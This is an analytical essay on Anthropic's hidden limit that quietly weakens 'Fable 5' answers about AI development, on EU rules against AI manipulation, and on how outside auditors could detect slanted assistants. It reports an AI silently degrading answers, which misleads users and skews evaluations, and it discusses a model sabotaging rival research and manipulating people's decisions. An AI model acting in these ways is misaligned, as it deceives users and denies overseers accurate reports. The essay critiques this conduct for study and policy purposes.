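1. A visible block tells people which requests the safeguard catches, and so what they have to work around.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to withstand repeated probing. Building one takes time, and a developer in a hurry has to make it broad.
3. A hidden safeguard gives no such feedback, so it can be narrow.
4. A narrow safeguard catches fewer honest users by mistake.

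Anthropic's statement relied on all of these points, and the company warned after the change that users might see more false positives. The argument is serious, but its last step is based only on how many honest users the safeguard affects and leaves out how much each of them loses. Suppose that, in every million requests, a hidden limit weakens the answers to 100 harmless ones and a visible limit reroutes 700 harmless ones. Someone who trusts a weakened answer may lose five hours, while someone who sees a notice may lose ten minutes. The hidden limit then wastes 500 hours and the visible one about 117. On these invented figures, the hidden limit does less damage only if it makes fewer than about 23 mistakes per million requests.

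Anthropic's own choices also weaken the argument that safeguards should be hidden to deny attackers feedback. It used visible handovers for biology and hacking, where a successful attacker might do enormous harm, but hid its safeguards for AI development. If the argument were sufficient, Anthropic should have hidden the biology safeguards first. The company could answer that it had worked on those classifiers for longer and could trust them to withstand probing. That would explain the difference, but it would make concealment a way to launch sooner, which is a weaker justification than protecting the public.

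### What users and evaluators lose

Jonathon Ready trains small models for his own travel website. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), he writes that if Claude gave him bad advice about one of them, he could not tell whether Claude was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had taken effect.

Suppose 5 per cent of ordinary answers are poor, and every answer under the hidden limit is poor. If the limit affects 0.03 per cent of a user's requests, it accounts for only 0.6 per cent of the poor answers. If it affects 30 per cent of an organisation's requests, it accounts for

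0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 90 per cent.

Nearly everyone who blamed the limit for a bad answer would be wrong, and the few who were right could not show it. Honest users lose confidence in the tool whether or not the limit caused the bad answer.

Hidden safeguards can also mislead evaluators. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, the model scored 88 per cent as Claude Mythos 5, the version with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and 84.3 per cent as Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed that a safeguard had handed 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts to Opus 4.8, which probably explains the lower score. If the safeguard had been hidden, an outside tester would have concluded that the model was slightly worse at programming. The same kind of mistake could be dangerous in a safety test. Someone measuring whether a model can speed up AI research would underestimate its ability, because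 the hidden limit weakens its answers on that subject.

Concealing a safeguard can also hide misalignment. In the system card, Anthropic considers the danger that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers, and judges the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low. But a rival who caught Fable 5 giving subtly bad advice about training a model could not have told whether the policy or the model's own aims were the cause. A developer that wants outsiders to report sabotage shouldn't have a hidden policy that gives them an innocent explanation for it. Early prototypes of the limit also made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, which a user could easily have taken for a malfunction.

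The most general objection to hidden safeguards is that they give the developer the kind of influence that safeguards are supposed to prevent. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation is wrong because the influence is deliberately hidden. Anthropic had announced its policy, so the influence was not entirely secret, but a person reading a weakened answer would not have known that it was weakened. Once a company has built a system for weakening answers on one subject, it can use it on others, such as advice about moving to a competitor or suing the company. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this, but its customers would have had no means of checking.

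### Publishing the rule and hiding the detection

The company could compromise by publishing the rule and concealing only how it detects violations. Similarly, tax authorities publish the tax code but keep secret how they choose which returns to inspect.

Anthropic's original policy almost fits this description, since the system card named the subject and estimated how much traffic the limit would affect. But the policy didn't include telling users when the limit affected them. The compromise therefore has to let users know which subjects the company restricts, what happens to a restricted request, and whether their own request was just restricted. The company can still keep its classifier, thresholds and training examples secret. The revised policy works this way. Anthropic's own apps show users which model answered, and outside software receives a refusal that includes a category.

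The nurse's question shows why users should be told when a safeguard limits an answer. She can ring a poisons centre if the assistant openly declines to give a fatal dose, but she may act on a vague answer that looks complete. Searching the records without telling her is different, because the search doesn't change her answer. Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days to look for misuse. It need not tell users which conversations its staff examine, as long as users know that staff may examine any of them.

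Publishing the rule also makes outside checks practical. Suppose an auditor who does not know about the limit compares Fable 5 with an unrestricted version. If 5 per cent of ordinary answers are poor, a limit affecting 0.03 per cent of random requests barely changes the total, and by the usual sample-size formula the auditor would need to send about nine million requests to each version. An auditor who knows that the limit covers chip design can ask only about chip design, and could detect the limit with a few dozen questions if every restricted answer is poor.

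Under this compromise, attackers learn something from each notice, so the developer has to build a sturdier classifier and tolerate more false positives until then. A developer might also want to delay notice while investigating a particular account, much as a bank does not tell a suspected money launderer about its inquiries. Such a delay is defensible if it is brief, concerns named accounts and leaves a record that an outsider can inspect. This exception would not have justified the June 2026 policy, which weakened answers based on their subject and had no end date.

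### What the EU bans

A promise to be open binds a company only until it changes its mind. In the European Union the law goes further. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies when all of these elements are present:

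1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. This covers a shop that gives its assistant secret instructions as well as the company that built the model.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A subliminal technique might be an image that appears too briefly for anyone to notice.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably reducing their ability to make an informed decision.
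4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, whether to those people or to others.

The law's preamble includes techniques that people notice but can't resist, so the law avoids the philosophers' dispute about whether manipulation has to be hidden. The preamble also says that the law can apply even if nobody intends the harm, and that ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the word "purposefully" broadly enough to include a system that picked up manipulative techniques in training without its developer wanting this, although the word seems to exclude accidents.

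Several cases from earlier sections show how much the ban leaves out. The assessments in the table are interpretations of the article's wording, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| Case | Forbidden technique | Changed decision | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that secretly promotes risky investments | Yes | Likely for some users | Yes, if people lose their savings |
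| Agent in the farming trial | Doubtful, since its arguments were honest | Yes, for most choices of method | Unlikely, since both options were sound |
| Two-point lean between accounting programs | No | For about two firms in 100 | No |
| Fable 5's hidden limit | Arguably deceptive | Possibly | Rarely |

The ban is aimed at serious abuse. Changing a person's opinion, however much, does not violate it unless the change leads to a harmful decision, so most slanted AI output is legal. This limit is sensible for a ban with such heavy fines, because a law against every unnoticed influence would also cover ordinary teaching, such as history lessons.

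### Enforcing the ban when nobody complains

Regulators can act before anyone is harmed if harm is reasonably likely. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority. The easiest cases to prove will be those with documents. If a company wrote instructions telling its assistant to hide a sales pitch, regulators can establish the company's aim from those instructions without asking customers what they noticed.

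Without such documents, a regulator has to demonstrate the effect by comparing groups of people, and the comparison identifies nobody in particular. Let a be the share of people who choose an option after consulting the leaning assistant, and b the share who would have chosen it after neutral advice. If the lean put nobody off, the chance that it decided the choice of a given person who took that option is

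(a − b) / a.

For the accounting lean, this chance is (52 − 50) / 52, or about 4 per cent. If half the analysts in the farming trial would have chosen each method after neutral advice, it is (86 − 50) / 86, or 42 per cent. Even that exceptionally strong lean would fail a "more likely than not" test for every analyst, although its effect on the group is beyond reasonable doubt. The chance exceeds one half only when the assistant more than doubles the share of people who choose the option.

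Individual claims for compensation would therefore usually fail. A regulator is better placed, because the article also covers distortion of the behaviour of "a group of persons". It is less clear how to assess harm to a group. If ten million people each lose €5, the total is €50 million, but no individual has lost much. The article can be read either way on whether to assess the total or the individual losses.

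The largest obstacle is that somebody must first have a reason to look. With no victim to complain, detection depends on employees who report what they know, competitors who test each other's products, and routine audits. The hidden limit on Fable 5 became public because Anthropic disclosed it and a few people read the system card closely.

### Three frameworks on manipulation

Besides the ban, there are rules about preparing for manipulation before it happens. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. Signatories must always assess four dangers, including "harmful manipulation", which means strategically distorting what people believe or do by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. The code specifically mentions long conversations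 and influence that people can't reasonably detect, so it addresses hidden influence more directly than the other two frameworks do.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the framework's threshold for manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. Reaching the threshold leads to further safety measures.

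OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion and left it to other rules, such as limits on political campaigning and investigations of propaganda networks. There is a case for this change, since persuasion rarely kills people directly and a company can close a propagandist's account. But closing accounts does not help when the model itself is slanted. OpenAI has signed the EU code, so it still has to assess manipulation for European regulators.

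All three would probably miss a small accidental lean, partly because they mainly address severe, large-scale harm. The code covers strategic distortion, Google DeepMind's rules apply only to severe harm, and OpenAI's remaining rules mostly address users who want to mislead others. Anthropic did test Fable 5 for political even-handedness and usefulness in influence campaigns, but these were routine checks outside its thresholds for catastrophic risk. A lean in everyday advice is too mild for the frameworks to cover, and consumer law depends on someone first noticing a bad deal.

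### The French proposals

*Protéger sans empêcher* ("protecting without preventing"), a French report of November 2026, addresses part of this gap. In February the government had asked the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique (CIANum), the state's advisory council on AI and digital technology, to study the vulnerabilities that generative AI creates. The council appointed a commission of nine experts, who held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations. The report concludes that existing law deals with these vulnerabilities only partially and is poorly suited to them. It includes a section on how opaque AI decisions are to users.

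The commission thinks the burden of protection should not fall on users or their families. Boursorama's *IA générative : des experts appellent Macron à mieux protéger les utilisateurs* (2026) lists proposals that include independent evaluations before and after a system goes on sale. Public authorities and accredited researchers would also get access to data on how companies train and make money from their models, and how people use them. Vidal's *IA générative : des experts pointent le risque de dépendance* adds a ban on disguised advertising and a requirement that developers build in limits on flattery from the start.

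Data on how companies make money would be particularly useful because it shows what a company might want its assistant to favor. Evaluation after release matters too, since a company can change an assistant's instructions overnight. But the commission can only advise, and the definitions would be hard to write. Entrevue (2026) identifies the main difficulty as distinguishing legitimate help from an interaction that exploits someone's fragility. For example, an encouraging answer to a lonely person could be either.

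The council reports that 16 per cent of French people used generative AI to refine their choice in the last municipal elections, which shows why it took elections seriously. Suppose the same share of those who voted used it, and assistants moved one in 20 of these users from one candidate to another. The first candidate would lose 0.8 percentage points and the second would gain 0.8, changing the gap between them by 1.6 points. That is enough to decide a close race, and few of the affected voters would have any reason to complain.

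### What an outside auditor would need

Comparing decisions, questioning a model and examining its calculations each require a different kind of access. The table compares these requirements with the access outsiders could count on in December 2026.

| What the auditor needs | Purpose | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of answers to the same kind of question | Find a small lean | Mostly, for anyone who can pay and whom the company allows |
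| The public version with its full instructions, and a version without safeguards | Tell a lean in the model from one in the instructions | Only to regulators and chosen evaluators |
| Random assignment of users, or anonymous records of use | Measure the effect on decisions | Rarely |
| The model's calculations and training data | Find the cause, or a hidden aim | Only to regulators and chosen evaluators |
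| Notice of every change | Know whether old results still apply | At the company's discretion |

The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and enforce its requests with fines. But these powers are for checking whether a developer meets its duties and for investigating risks on a very large scale. A two-point lean in advice about accounting software is unlikely to qualify, and independent researchers can't use the powers.

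Signatories of the code must also have qualified outside evaluators assess the dangers it lists, including manipulation. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and find no suitable evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal for manipulation, because far more people know how to test a model's hacking ability than its effect on a population's opinions.

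Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives vetted researchers a right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. It is the closest existing model for what the French commission wants, but it covers an assistant only if the European Commission has designated it as one of these services. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. It focuses mainly on catastrophes such as mass deaths.

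Voluntary outside testing depends on the company inviting testers in. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 itself, and brought in the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, for some of the rest. These two organisations mainly examined hacking, autonomy and misaligned behaviour. OpenAI let outside investigators work on its premises after the Hugging Face break-in, which shows that a company can give outsiders deep access when it wants to. Those investigators had a known incident to explain, whereas an audit of a model's leanings would have to start without one and continue for as long as people used the product.

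An auditor also needs to be independent of the company. If the company pays for the audit, chooses the auditor and approves the report, readers have little reason to trust a finding of no bias. Financial auditing has struggled with the same conflict for decades, even though accountants agree on what a correct balance sheet looks like. There is no such agreement about neutral advice on a tram line. An auditor could avoid part of this problem by publishing how often the assistant recommends each option, without judging whether the result is biased. The auditor might report, for example, that the assistant recommended program A in 52 per cent of 20,000 conversations and the tram line in 61 per cent. Readers could then decide whether that bothers them.

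An outside group could start making such measurements now, without new legislation, by asking the leading assistants a fixed set of questions every month and publishing the results. A company might recognise the questions and adjust its assistant's answers, so the group would have to keep some of them secret. This is the same compromise as before, in which the auditor publishes the rule but hides the method of detection. These measurements would cover only the advice itself. As of December 2026, only the companies can reliably measure how that advice affects users' decisions.
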